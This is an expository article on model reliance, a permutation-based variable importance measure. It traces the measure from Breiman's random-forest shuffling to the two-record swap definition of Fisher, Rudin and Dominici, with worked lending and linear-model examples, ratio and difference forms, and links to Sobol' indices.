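# Model reliance: measuring how much a fitted model's accuracy depends on one input by swapping independent draws of it

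## What it means for a fitted model to rely on an input

Model reliance measures how much a prediction model's accuracy depends on one of its inputs. It applies to a model that is already built and will not change, and it is one of the methods statisticians call variable importance measures. The term "model reliance" comes from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), who point out that variable importance measures can help an analyst learn which inputs need precise measurement, gain some insight into a model too complicated to read, or work out where it is likely to fail.

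A lender might use a fixed formula to predict whether loan applicants will repay, based on their income, existing debts, years in their current job and a few other things. One way to measure how much the formula depends on income is to ask how much worse its predictions would get if the income field carried no information, while the formula and the rest of the application stayed the same. If the formula would make just as many mistakes, it does not rely on income, even if its designers intended it to.

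The formula needs a number for income, so instead of leaving the field blank, we can copy in the income of another applicant picked at random. The figures are still realistic incomes, but they're unrelated to the applicants they're assigned to.

### The terms

A fitted model is a prediction function whose parameters are fixed. For example, weighted sums of the inputs form a class of functions, and fitting selects a single function, f, from that class by choosing the weights. X1 denotes the input of interest (or a group of inputs), X2 the remaining inputs, and Y the outcome.

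A loss function measures the error of a single prediction. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is squared error, (Y − f(X1, X2))², which weights large errors much more heavily than small ones. For categories, the usual choice is 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the predicted category is right and 1 if it is wrong, so its average is the share of records the model gets wrong.

Expected loss is the average loss over the whole population, which for the lender means everyone who might ever apply. Nobody observes that average, but the lender can estimate it by computing the average loss in a sample, such as last year's applicants. Another year's applicants would give a slightly different estimate.

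The joint distribution of income and repayment gives the share of the population with each combination of the two. The marginal distribution of income gives the share at each income level, regardless of repayment. Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict the other, and each joint share is then the product of the two corresponding marginal shares.

Suppose half the applicants have high incomes and half have low incomes, and that 90% of high earners repay, compared with 40% of low earners. The lender's rule uses only income, predicting repayment for high earners and default for low earners.

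| Income | Outcome | The rule is | Share of applicants | Share if income and outcome were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Repays | right | 45% | 32.5% |
| High | Defaults | wrong | 5% | 17.5% |
| Low | Repays | wrong | 20% | 32.5% |
| Low | Defaults | right | 30% | 17.5% |

The rule is wrong for 25% of actual applicants. The last column keeps both marginal distributions (half the incomes are still high, and 65% of people still repay) but makes income and repayment independent, and the rule is then wrong 50% of the time. Model reliance is the ratio of the second expected loss to the first, which is 2 here. A model that doesn't use the input has a reliance of 1.

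The conditional mean function gives the average outcome for each combination of inputs. With repayment coded as 1 and default as 0, it equals 0.9 for high earners and 0.4 for low earners. No other function of the inputs has a lower expected squared error. The conditional mean function is a property of the population, and in practice nobody knows it. A fitted model may or may not come close to it. The lender's rule is a different function, since it outputs only 1 or 0.

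### Breiman's shuffling procedure

Random forests made it common to measure an input's importance by scrambling its values. A decision tree sorts a record through a series of splits (is income above 30,000?) until it reaches a prediction. A random forest is a large collection of such trees, each grown on a slightly different version of the data, which vote on the answer. Forests predict well, but hardly anyone can follow how hundreds of trees produce a prediction. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman proposed a way to get some information out of them. For a classification problem, it works as follows.

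1. For each tree, draw a training set from the original records at random, with replacement. Some records come up more than once, and about a third do not come up at all. These are the tree's out-of-bag records.
2. Grow the tree on the records drawn.
3. Take the out-of-bag records and shuffle the values of one input among them. Leave the other inputs and the outcomes alone.
4. Run the altered records down the tree and save its classifications.
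5. Once the forest is complete, collect for each record the votes of those trees that did not train on it. The class with the most votes is the prediction. Count how often it is wrong.
6. Report the percentage increase over the error rate that the same out-of-bag voting gives with every input intact.

Breiman grew the trees to full size without pruning them, so each tree fits its training records too closely for its error on them to be a reliable estimate of its error on new records. He therefore tested each tree only on its out-of-bag records, which were not used to train it. This made a separate test set unnecessary. Breiman cited earlier experiments in which out-of-bag error was as accurate an estimate as the error on a test set the same size as the training set.

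One of Breiman's examples used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. He then trained a random forest on that vote alone and got an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

In a data set on diabetes, shuffling input 2 raised the error by far the most, followed by inputs 8 and 6. A forest that used only input 2 had an error of 29.7%, and adding input 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, compared with 23.1% for a forest that used all eight inputs. Breiman attributed this to input 8 carrying some of the same information as input 2. The full forest used both, so shuffling either one raised its error, but a forest that already had input 2 gained little from input 8. The shuffled error therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy an input would add to a smaller model.

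### The missing target

The average loss in a sample estimates the expected loss in the population. The shuffled loss also needs a population counterpart. Without one, we cannot say whether a given figure is too high or how much it would change with a new sample. When two programs give different figures, we also cannot tell whether one is wrong or whether they are estimating different things.

Breiman did not supply the counterpart. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, an essay from the same year, he wrote that importance "does not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition" and that the problem "begs for research" (Breiman, 2001).

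Several candidates were available. The target could be the extra error of one typical tree, or that of the forest's combined vote. It could belong to the particular forest sitting on the analyst's computer, or to the ideal predictor that the forest approximates. Even the 2001 procedure has had more than one reading. Breiman's text pools the votes before counting mistakes, and SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, a software manual, follows it in this. But Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, take the original to mean an error for each tree, averaged over trees afterwards, and they remark that Breiman gave no formula. (By 2003, according to the SAS manual, Breiman and his collaborator Cutler had also given up misclassification as the loss, because it was too volatile with many inputs.)

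This had practical consequences. Bénard and colleagues went through the code of four widely used random forest packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three distinct versions of the measure, which practitioners had been using interchangeably. The versions differ in whether they compute the error tree by tree or for the whole forest, and in whether they use out-of-bag records or a test set. As the sample grows, they do not all converge to the same quantity, so they can rank the same inputs differently even with unlimited data.

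Ishwaran (2007), in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests*, found the shuffling method "too difficult to analyze theoretically in any detail" and studied a substitute, in which a record that reaches a split on the input of interest goes left or right at random there and at every split below. This made it possible to prove theorems, but about the substitute rather than the shuffling method. Ishwaran reports a reviewer's example in which a useless input happens to supply a split near the top of a tree. The random turns from there on also scramble the useful splits underneath, so the useless input looks informative.

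*Reinforcement Learning Trees* (Zhu, Zeng and Kosorok, 2012), a working paper published in a journal in 2015, defined an input's importance in terms of the population. It proposed a new kind of tree that chooses each split by the importance of the inputs, and it needed a precise definition to prove that these trees converge on the right answer. The definition uses an independent copy of the input, meaning a second value drawn from the same marginal distribution but unrelated to the record it goes into. Importance is the expected squared change in the conditional mean function when the copy replaces the original, divided by that function's expected squared error with the original input. On this view, shuffling a column imitates the independent copy using the available data.

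Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013; journal version 2017), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, credit Zhu and colleagues with the formalisation and state it as the expected squared error with the copy minus the expected squared error without it. For the conditional mean function, this difference equals the numerator of the earlier ratio. Gregorutti and colleagues also note that shuffling an input breaks its link to the other inputs as well as to the outcome. Replacing the input with the copy also breaks both links.

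Both definitions use the conditional mean function where a user would expect the fitted model, so importance in this sense depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcome. The value computed by shuffling a data set depends heavily on the algorithm that produced the model, and it does not necessarily converge to that importance. Convergence had been proved for a simplified kind of forest with independent inputs, but in 2013 Gregorutti and colleagues described the question as still open for Breiman's own forests.

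Neither definition helps the lender much, because the lender's formula is fixed and may be far from the conditional mean. Fisher and colleagues covered this case in a 2018 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2019. They let f be any fixed prediction function, good or bad, and compared its expected loss on the original input with its expected loss when an independent copy replaces that input. They also scrambled the input to the model as a whole, whereas the usual forest measure scrambles it separately for each tree, so their definition doesn't require trees. Here too, the practice was older than the definition. Breiman's essay already included a logistic regression (a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) whose inputs he shuffled in a test set, but no one had stated what such a calculation estimates.

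### The model, nature and causes

Fisher and colleagues chose the word "reliance" over "importance" to make clear that they were describing prediction models. A question about a model is easy to confuse with a question about the world. Consider a second lender, in the same population as before, who predicts that everybody will repay. This rule is wrong 35% of the time, and it stays wrong 35% of the time when the incomes are scrambled. Its reliance on income is 1. Income still separates people who repay 90% of the time from people who repay 40% of the time; the rule simply makes no use of that. (35% is also well below the 50% that the first lender's rule reaches on scrambled incomes, so scrambling an input is a different test from building a model without it.)

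Breiman's essay gives a real example of this, using data on 155 hepatitis patients with 19 inputs and survival or death as the outcome. Shuffling the inputs of a random forest singled out inputs 12 and 17, but neither was among the top three when Breiman shuffled the inputs of a logistic regression for the same patients.

He thought that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data, so he did not conclude that shuffling is useless for learning about nature. The forest was the more accurate of the two models, with an error of 12.3% against 17.4%. (Predicting survival for everyone would have given 20.6%.) A forest given only input 12 had an error of 14.3%, as did one given only input 17, which suggests that the pattern in the original forest was real.

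Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) argue in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that the fitted model is only a surrogate for the unknown process that generated the data. They conclude that an importance measure should start from an index defined on the population, and that the uncertainty from using a model should enter only later, in estimation and in the statistical guarantees. This seems right for scientific discovery, since a biologist has no special interest in one particular fitted model. But an applicant whom a lender has turned down is interested in the lender's formula itself, because it determined the decision.

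Neither kind of measure shows whether an input causes the outcome. The online chapter *Feature Importance and Variable Selection* explains that a high score shows the model relied on a variable for prediction under the observed data distribution, but does not imply that intervening on the variable would change the outcome. Suppose the lender's formula also uses the number of other lenders that have recently looked up the applicant's credit file. People in financial trouble apply to many lenders, so this number could predict default quite well. The formula could then rely on it heavily, even though erasing the lookups from the file would not help anyone repay.

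## Defining reliance by swapping one input between two independent records

Fisher and colleagues define model reliance with two records rather than a shuffled column. Suppose the lender picks two applicants from the population independently and at random. Applicant a earns 52,000, owes 3,000 and repays. Applicant b earns 18,000, owes 9,000 and defaults. The lender then makes up a third record with b's debt and default but a's income. The formula predicts an outcome from an income of 52,000 and a debt of 9,000, and the loss function compares that prediction with the default. For a single pair, the swap could raise or lower the loss, so the definition averages the loss over every pair the lender might draw.

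In symbols, the two records are (Yᵃ, X1ᵃ, X2ᵃ) and (Yᵇ, X1ᵇ, X2ᵇ). Each follows the population's distribution, and neither depends on the other. With L for the loss of a prediction and E for the average over the population, the original loss and the switched loss are

e_orig = E[ L(Yᵇ, f(X1ᵇ, X2ᵇ)) ]

e_switch = E[ L(Yᵇ, f(X1ᵃ, X2ᵇ)) ]

The two lines differ in a single superscript. (Fisher and colleagues' explanation of their formula contains a slip: it gives b as the source of the swapped value too, which would leave the record unchanged.) Model reliance is the ratio of the two losses, and the difference form subtracts one from the other:

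MR = e_switch / e_orig

difference = e_switch − e_orig

L can be any loss that is never negative, such as squared error or 0-1 loss. Either applicant can supply the income, because a and b follow the same distribution.

*Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (Merrick) and *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for importance measures, give the difference form with one record and a random value from the input's marginal distribution, instead of two records. These definitions agree with the two-record one if the new value is independent of the record it goes into. Merrick infers this independence from the value's marginal distribution, but that isn't enough, because the applicant's own income also follows the marginal distribution of income and helps predict repayment. Independence depends on where the lender gets the value, and taking it from a separate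 applicant guarantees it.

The formula can also leave unstated whether the replacement value depends on the other inputs. In model reliance, it is independent of them. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) writes the same difference for both cases and shows that they give different quantities.

### What the swap keeps and what it breaks

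In the population, outcome and inputs have a joint distribution p(y, x1, x2). In the swapped records, the distribution is p(x1) × p(y, x2).

The swap preserves the factor p(x1), the marginal distribution of X1. If a tenth of applicants earn more than 50,000, a tenth of the swapped records also show incomes above that amount. The swap also preserves the factor p(y, x2), the joint distribution of the outcome and the remaining inputs, because both come from b. Debt predicts default as well in the swapped records as it did before. A rise in loss therefore can't come from unusual incomes or from debt becoming less informative.

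Some ways of scrambling an input lack these properties. Fisher and colleagues mention an older measure for neural networks that adds random noise to an input. The noise spreads the values out, and the loss then depends on how much noise the analyst chose to add, whereas swapping has no such setting.

The swap breaks every link between X1 and the rest of the record. X1ᵃ is independent of Yᵇ and X2ᵇ jointly, which is a stronger condition than being independent of each separately. Suppose that X1 and X2 are two fair coins and that Y records whether they match. Neither coin alone predicts Y, and neither predicts the other, so there are no links between pairs to break. Still, a model that predicts Y from both coins is always right, and after the swap it is wrong half the time.

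Like shuffling, the swap also breaks the link between X1 and X2. It can pair a high income with the debts and job history of someone who has never had one, and some of the resulting combinations may not exist in the population.

### A linear example

Let X1 and X2 both be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9, so that one is rarely high when the other is low. The outcome is

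Y = X1 + X2 + ε

where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of both inputs. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, which here is also the conditional mean function, and the loss is squared error.

On an original record the model's error is just ε, so e_orig = E[ε²] = 1. On a swapped record the error is

Yᵇ − f(X1ᵃ, X2ᵇ) = (X1ᵇ + X2ᵇ + εᵇ) − (X1ᵃ + X2ᵇ) = X1ᵇ − X1ᵃ + εᵇ

The three remaining terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected square of their sum is the sum of their variances, so e_switch = 3. Model reliance is 3 and the difference is 2.

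The correlation of 0.9 appears nowhere in this calculation, because X2ᵇ cancels. With a correlation of 0 or 0.99 the answer would still be 3. A general formula that Fisher and colleagues derive for linear models under squared error confirms it. For a model with weights β1 and β2,

MR = 1 + (2 / e_orig) × (β1 Cov(Y, X1) − β1β2 Cov(X1, X2))

where Cov is the covariance. Here Cov(Y, X1) is 1.9 and Cov(X1, X2) is 0.9, so the bracket equals 1 and MR equals 3. The correlation enters twice, with opposite signs.

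The cancellation depends on the model giving X2 its true weight. The model x1 + 0.5x2 leaves half of X2's contribution in its error. After the swap, the error also contains X1ᵇ. When the inputs are positively correlated, X1ᵇ tends to have the same sign as X2ᵇ, so the two terms tend to reinforce each other. The difference is 2 when the inputs are uncorrelated but 2.9 when their correlation is 0.9.

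Correlation also matters if we hold something other than the model fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues consider two inputs that are equally correlated with the outcome, with all three variables normal and of variance 1. They keep the correlation with the outcome at τ, vary the correlation c between the inputs, and use the conditional mean function as the model for each c. Both weights are then τ/(1 + c), and the difference for either input is 2(τ/(1 + c))². With τ at 0.6, the difference falls from 0.72 when c is 0 to 0.20 when c is 0.9. They explain that when one input is scrambled, the other still carries similar information. It does, but a fixed model cannot shift weight to the intact input. The difference falls only because the model's weights, which were set before the scrambling, are smaller when c is larger.

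### Swapping several inputs together

X1 can be a group of inputs. The lender might ask how much the formula depends on its employment inputs: job title, sector and years in the post. Applicant a then supplies all three, and applicant b supplies the rest.

Grouping is especially natural when one measurement takes up many columns. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, predicted aircraft landing distance from flight data in which each parameter is a curve over time, which they coded as a set of coefficients. An airline may well want to know the importance of a whole curve, but it has little use for the importance of one coefficient.

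They found that the importance of a group is not, in general, the sum of the importances of its members. In the linear example, if both inputs come from record a, the prediction X1ᵃ + X2ᵃ is independent of Yᵇ. The variance of the prediction is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and the variance of Y is 4.8, so e_switch is 8.6 and the difference is 7.6. Swapping the inputs one at a time gives differences of 2 and 2, which add up to only 4. With a correlation of −0.9, the two inputs nearly cancel in every record, so their sum hardly varies and swapping the pair gives a difference of only 0.4, while the single swaps still add up to 4. The difference for the pair equals the sum of the single differences only when the correlation is 0.

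All inputs in a group must come from the same record. If X1 came from a and X2 from a third applicant c, the difference would be 5.8 rather than 7.6, because this would also break the link between X1 and X2. For the same reason, Gregorutti and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every column of a group when they work with data. To compare groups of different sizes, they divide each group's importance by its number of inputs, partly because they prefer the smaller of two groups that matter equally.

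### Ratio or difference

The ratio and the difference rank a single model's inputs in the same order under a given loss, since e_orig is the same for all of them, but they can rank two models differently. If one model's loss rises from 1 to 3, its ratio is 3 and its difference is 2. If another model's loss rises from 4 to 8, its ratio is lower (2) but its difference is higher (4).

Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio so that results would be comparable across problems whatever the scale of Y. The difference has the units of the loss, so recording the outcome of the linear example in units a hundred times smaller, and rescaling the model to match, changes the difference from 2 to 20,000 but leaves the ratio at 3. The ratio is also easy to explain, since a ratio of 3 means that the loss triples, an increase of 200%.

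The ratio's weakness is its denominator. The table shows the linear example with different amounts of noise in the outcome but the same model and inputs.

| Variance of the noise | e_orig | e_switch | Ratio (MR) | Difference | Difference divided by variance of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 102 | 1.02 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 201 | 2 | 0.52 |

The model uses X1 in the same way in every row, but the ratio ranges from almost 1 to 201. The ratio is also very sensitive to the noise variance when that variance is small. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the ratio would drop from 201 to 101, while the difference would stay at 2. For a model that is never wrong, such as the one that sees both coins, the ratio is undefined. Borgonovo and colleagues assume such a perfect predictor in some of their theorems, which they state for the difference.

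The difference is also easier to handle statistically than the ratio. It is the average change in loss over pairs of records, so standard theory for such averages gives the error of an estimate directly. The ratio of two estimated averages needs a further approximation, and Fisher and colleagues' error bounds for it require an extra assumption that keeps the original loss away from zero.

They suggest removing the units by dividing the difference by the variance of Y, which can be estimated without a model. The last column of the table shows the result. It behaves much better than the ratio when the noise is small, but it again depends on the correlation between the inputs. With uncorrelated inputs and a noise variance of 1, Y has a variance of 3 instead of 4.8, so the same difference of 2 becomes 0.67 instead of 0.42.

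The normalised difference can exceed 1, so it is not a share of anything. Burk and colleagues measured importance as the fall in R². Since R² is 1 minus the squared-error loss divided by the variance of Y, this fall equals the normalised difference. In simulated data with the outcome 2x1 + x3 plus a little noise, they found an importance of 1.62 for x1. This is close to what the definition implies. If the inputs have variance 1, the conditional mean function has a difference of 8 and the outcome has a variance of about 5, which gives 1.6. R² is never above 1, so a fall of 1.62 must leave it below zero, which means the scrambled model predicts worse than always guessing the average outcome.

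Both the difference and the ratio are in current use. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) uses the difference, while *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) uses a ratio of root mean squared errors. In the linear example, that ratio would be the square root of 3, about 1.73, whereas model reliance is 3. Readers need to know which form and loss an importance score uses before comparing it with another.

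I would use the ratio to describe one model to a general audience, and the difference when the original loss is small or the uncertainty of the estimate matters.

### A target on the population

Once we have chosen a form, the value depends on the model, the loss function and the population, not on which records the analyst collected, the order of a random shuffle, or the software.

Bénard and colleagues derived the limits that importance values from random forest packages approach as the sample grows. For a forest that has learned the linear example perfectly, their formulas give X1 a value of 2 in both scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and the R package ranger, but 1 in the package randomForestSRC. (The proofs assume inputs within a bounded range, so normal inputs only illustrate the formulas.) In randomForestSRC, each tree gets its own shuffle of X1, and the forest averages the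 trees' predictions before computing the error. The many borrowed values of X1 average out to 0, so the forest's prediction is in effect X2 alone, and its loss rises from 1 to 2 instead of to 3.

Under this definition, 2 is the difference form of model reliance, while 1 instead measures what happens when the forest averages X1 away. Another package, randomForest, divides the score by the standard deviation of the changes in error. Bénard and colleagues call this questionable because that standard deviation is close to zero for an input with no influence, so a useless input could get a high score.

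Merrick also distinguishes the population quantity from a version for the data at hand, which averages over all possible replacement values but only over the records in the data set. Shuffling a column a thousand times and averaging the results removes the chance variation between shuffles, but the average still depends on which records were sampled.

Model reliance does depend on the population. If the lender uses the same formula in a town where incomes vary less, borrowed incomes will be closer to the applicants' own, and the swap will increase the error less. In the linear example, cutting the variance of X1 from 1 to 0.25 lowers e_switch from 3 to 1.5 and leaves e_orig at 1, so model reliance falls from 3 to 1.5 even though the model is the same.

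## What the increase in loss measures

Swapping an input can raise the loss only by changing predictions, and a changed prediction is sometimes better than the old one. When the lender predicts repayment from income alone, the swap gives half the applicants an income from the other group, which reverses their predictions. Three quarters of these predictions were correct before the swap, so 37.5% of all applicants are now newly misclassified. The remaining quarter, 12.5% of all applicants, are now classified correctly. The error rate therefore rises by the difference, 25 percentage points.

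Squared error has a similar split, which gives a precise account of what model reliance measures.

### How far predictions move, and whether it hurts

Write X1′ for the borrowed value, and let Y, X1 and X2 all belong to the record that receives it. The error on the swapped record is the original error plus the distance the prediction has moved:

Y − f(X1′, X2) = [Y − f(X1, X2)] + [f(X1, X2) − f(X1′, X2)]

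Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The first square has the expected value e_orig, so subtracting e_orig leaves

e_switch − e_orig = E[(f(X) − f(X1′, X2))²] + 2E[(Y − f(X))(f(X) − f(X1′, X2))]

where f(X) is short for f(X1, X2).

The first term is the average squared change in the predictions. It is never negative, and it doesn't involve Y, so the lender could estimate it without knowing who repaid.

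The second term depends on whether predictions move away from the outcome or towards it. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for an applicant who repays, an outcome coded as 1. If the swap lowers the prediction to 0.3, the squared error rises by 0.33, of which 0.09 is the squared movement and 0.24 is the second term, positive because the prediction moved away from 1. If the swap raises the prediction to 0.9, the squared movement is still 0.09, but the second term is −0.24, so the squared error falls by 0.15.

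For the conditional mean function, the second term is zero. Given X1, X2 and X1′, the movement is a fixed number, and the average of Y is still f(X) because X1′ comes from an unrelated record and carries no information about Y. The average error is therefore zero for every combination of values, and so is its product with the movement. This leaves only the squared movement as the increase in loss.

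Borgonovo and colleagues prove the same equality for a perfect predictor, whose error is always zero. The equality also holds when the outcome is noisy, as long as the model predicts the conditional mean. The squared change in the conditional mean is also the limit that Bénard and colleagues derived for the importance scores in scikit-learn and ranger, provided that the trees converge to that mean.

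For a model that differs from the conditional mean, the increase in loss generally has both terms. For example, let Y = X1 + ε, where X1 and the noise ε are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true weight on X1 is 1, and the model f(x1) = βx1 gives it weight β.

| Weight β | e_orig | Squared movement | Second term | Difference | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
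| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 0.6 |

With a weight of 0.5, the model underestimates the effect of X1. Its predictions don't move much, but they tend to move away from the outcome, so the second term is positive. With a weight of 2, the model overestimates the effect, and some of the movement corrects the overestimate, so the second term is negative. The models with weights 1 and 2 have the same model reliance, although the original loss is twice as large with weight 2.

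### Any linear model

In every row of the table, the difference is twice the weight. This follows from the formula for linear models that Fisher and colleagues derived, which simplifies to

difference = 2β1 Cov(Y − β2X2, X1)

The two-term split shows where it comes from. The swap moves the prediction by β1(X1 − X1′), which has an expected square of 2β1² Var(X1). The second term is 2β1 times the covariance between X1 and the model's error, or

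2β1 Cov(Y − β2X2, X1) − 2β1² Var(X1)

When we add the two, the variances cancel.

The quantity Y − β2X2 is the part of the outcome left after subtracting the other inputs' contribution to the prediction. The difference therefore depends on the weight of X1 and on how strongly X1 covaries with this remainder. The table has no other inputs, and the covariance of Y and X1 is 1.

The formula requires squared error and a linear model, but it holds even if the true relationship is curved, the inputs are correlated, or the weights are wrong. Fisher and colleagues point out that it also covers additive models of the form g1(X1) + g2(X2), with g1(X1) replacing β1X1, because scrambling X1 also scrambles g1(X1).

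Doubling β1 while leaving the other weights alone therefore doubles the difference, even if the predictions get worse. So a large difference is not evidence that a model gives an input the right weight.

Another special case is the model with the lowest expected squared error among linear models with an intercept. Its error is uncorrelated with X1, because otherwise changing β1 could reduce the loss. The second term is therefore zero and the difference is 2β1² Var(X1), even if the conditional mean is nonlinear.

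### Using an input without gaining from it

Suppose a lender's scoring rule awards points for the last digit of the applicant's phone number, which has nothing to do with repayment. In the simplest version, the model is f(x1) = bx1, where x1 is the digit, and the repayment outcome Y has mean 0 and is independent of X1. The covariance in the formula is then zero, so model reliance is 1 for any b.

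If b = 3, X1 also has mean 0, and both variances are 1, the loss is 10 both before and after the swap. The predictions change, and their squared movement is 18, but the second term is −18 and cancels it. Another applicant's digit is as useless for prediction as the applicant's own, so the swap does no further harm on average.

A reliance of 1 can therefore mean that the model ignores the input, or that it uses the input without gaining any accuracy. In the second case, dropping the input can improve the model. Here, setting b to 0 reduces the loss from 10 to 1.

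The distinction matters to an applicant turned down because of a phone number and to an auditor checking whether a formula uses a forbidden input, such as religion. Both should look at the squared movement, which is positive whenever swapping the input changes predictions. Fisher and colleagues contrast model reliance with an earlier measure of this kind, which records how much predictions are likely to change when the input is shuffled, whether or not the loss changes.

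The distinction between measures based on variance and measures based on loss is real for a fixed formula that is already built, as the phone digits show. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call the distinction artificial, but their argument concerns the conditional mean function. They are right in that case, because the second term is zero and both kinds of measure can capture the same quantity.

They also prove that, for the conditional mean, the difference is zero exactly when the input provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. This result requires the outcome to be the conditional mean plus noise that is independent of the inputs. One of their examples shows why the requirement is needed. Suppose Y is normal with mean X1 and variance X2, where the two inputs are independent. The best prediction under squared error is X1, so the difference for X2 is zero,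 even though X2 affects how far Y is likely to be from the prediction.

### Reliance below 1

In the last row of the table, the model predicts −X1 when it should predict X1. Its error on an original record is 2X1 + ε, with variance 5. On a swapped record the error is X1 + ε + X1′, with variance 3, so model reliance is 3/5. The model uses X1 in the wrong direction, so a random value gives a smaller error on average than the correct one. This could happen if somebody reversed the coding of a yes-or-no field after the lender had built the formula.

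For linear models, the covariance formula implies that model reliance is below 1 exactly when β1 and Cov(Y − β2X2, X1) have opposite signs. A value below 1 means that something is wrong with the model, but the weight on X1 may still be correct. In the earlier example, where the outcome is X1 + X2 + ε and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the model x1 + 2.5x2 has the correct weight on X1 but too large a weight on X2. When X2 is high, the model's predictions tend to be too high. X1 is usually high then too, so replacing it with an independent draw tends to lower the prediction and offset some of the excess. The original loss is 3.25 and the switched loss is 2.55, so model reliance is 0.78.

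A reliance below 1 also guarantees that a better model exists. Entering the same income for every applicant, say 20,000, gives some expected loss, and every other income gives its own. The switched loss is the average of these losses, weighted by how common each income is, because a borrowed income is independent of the record that receives it. At least one income must therefore give a loss no higher than the average. Entering that income for everyone gives a model that ignores income, so its reliance is 1, and its loss is no higher than e_switch, which is lower than e_orig. This works for any loss function. In the last row of the table, entering 0 for everyone reduces the loss from 5 to 2.

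The improved model may, however, fall outside the class of models the analyst is willing to consider. Fisher and colleagues give an argument for finding one inside the class. It applies when a list of numerical parameters specifies each model, any values are allowed, and three further conditions hold:

- The best model in the class has a reliance above 1.
- Reliance changes continuously with the parameters.
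- The loss is a convex function of the parameters, meaning that on a straight line between two models, it never rises above the straight line connecting their losses.

Along the straight line from the bad model's parameters to the best model's, reliance goes from below 1 to above 1, so it must equal 1 somewhere on the line. A convex loss cannot rise on a straight path to its minimum, so the model with reliance 1 is at least as accurate as the bad model. In the table, the path from a weight of −1 to a weight of 1 passes through 0, where reliance is 1 and the loss is 2.

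The first condition can fail if the class is restrictive. Suppose a scoring rule must give two inputs the same weight, f(x1, x2) = β(x1 + x2), while the outcome is X2 − 0.1X1 + ε, where both inputs and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The most accurate model in the class has a weight of 0.45 and a loss of about 1.61, yet its reliance on X1 is 0.94. The only rule in the class with a reliance of 1 has a weight of 0 and a loss of 2.01. Keeping the weight of 0.45 on X2 and entering 0 for X1 would reduce the loss to 1.31, but the two inputs would no longer have equal weights. The convexity condition fails for neural networks, so the argument doesn't guarantee a better model within the class, although one still exists outside it.

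### Additive functions and the factor of 2

The remaining formulas assume that the model is the conditional mean function, so only the squared movement is left.

Suppose first that this function is additive, which means that it is a sum of separate functions of each input, f1(X1) + f2(X2) + … . Swapping input j leaves every other part of the sum unchanged, so the prediction moves by fj(Xj) − fj(Xj′). These are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. The difference form of model reliance is therefore

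2 Var(fj(Xj))

as Gregorutti and colleagues proved. This holds whether or not the inputs are correlated.

The factor of 2 arises because the swap removes the input's correct contribution and also adds an irrelevant one. With the true weight of 1 in the table, the original loss is 1. Replacing everyone's X1 with the average removes the correct contribution without adding an irrelevant one, and the loss rises to 2. Borrowing values from other records instead also adds their variation to the predictions, and the loss rises to 3.

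This also explains why Burk and colleagues found an importance of 1.62. Half of that, 0.81, is roughly the share of the outcome's variance that comes from the input.

The functions can have any shape, so model reliance can be high even when an input is uncorrelated with the outcome. Suppose X1 follows a standard normal distribution and Y = X1² + ε, where ε has variance 1. The correlation between X1 and Y is zero because Y is high at both extremes of X1. But the variance of X1² is 2, so the difference is 4 and model reliance is 5.

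Gregorutti and colleagues caution that their result depends heavily on the additive form and that an equally simple expression seems hard to find without it.

### The total Sobol' index

If the inputs are independent, there is a formula that doesn't require additivity. It comes from sensitivity analysis, a field that studies how uncertainty about the inputs of a system, often a computer simulation, contributes to uncertainty about its output. With m for the conditional mean function, the total Sobol' index of X1 is

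E[Var(m(X) | X2)] / Var(Y)

The index starts from the variance that the best predictor, m, still has as X1 varies with X2 held fixed. This variance is averaged over the values of X2, then divided by the variance of the outcome. The result is the share of the outcome's variance that m explains but a new best predictor built from X2 alone does not.

Suppose X1 is independent of X2. For any fixed X2, m(X1, X2) and m(X1′, X2) are then independent draws from the same distribution, and their expected squared difference is twice its variance. Averaging over X2 gives

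difference = 2 × Var(Y) × total Sobol' index

If the inputs are independent and the model is close to the conditional mean, half the increase in loss from swapping an input is roughly how much the loss would rise if the analyst dropped that input and trained a good model again. Swapping gives this estimate without retraining.

The equality generally fails when inputs are correlated. Bénard and colleagues decompose the difference for the conditional mean into three nonnegative parts. In the example with outcome X1 + X2 + ε, the parts are as follows.

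| Part of the difference | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from rebuilding the best predictor without X1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Variance of the prediction, with X2 fixed, as the borrowed X1 varies | 1 | 1 |
| Squared gap between two averages of the prediction for a given X2: one over the X1 values that occur with it, one over borrowed values | 0 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

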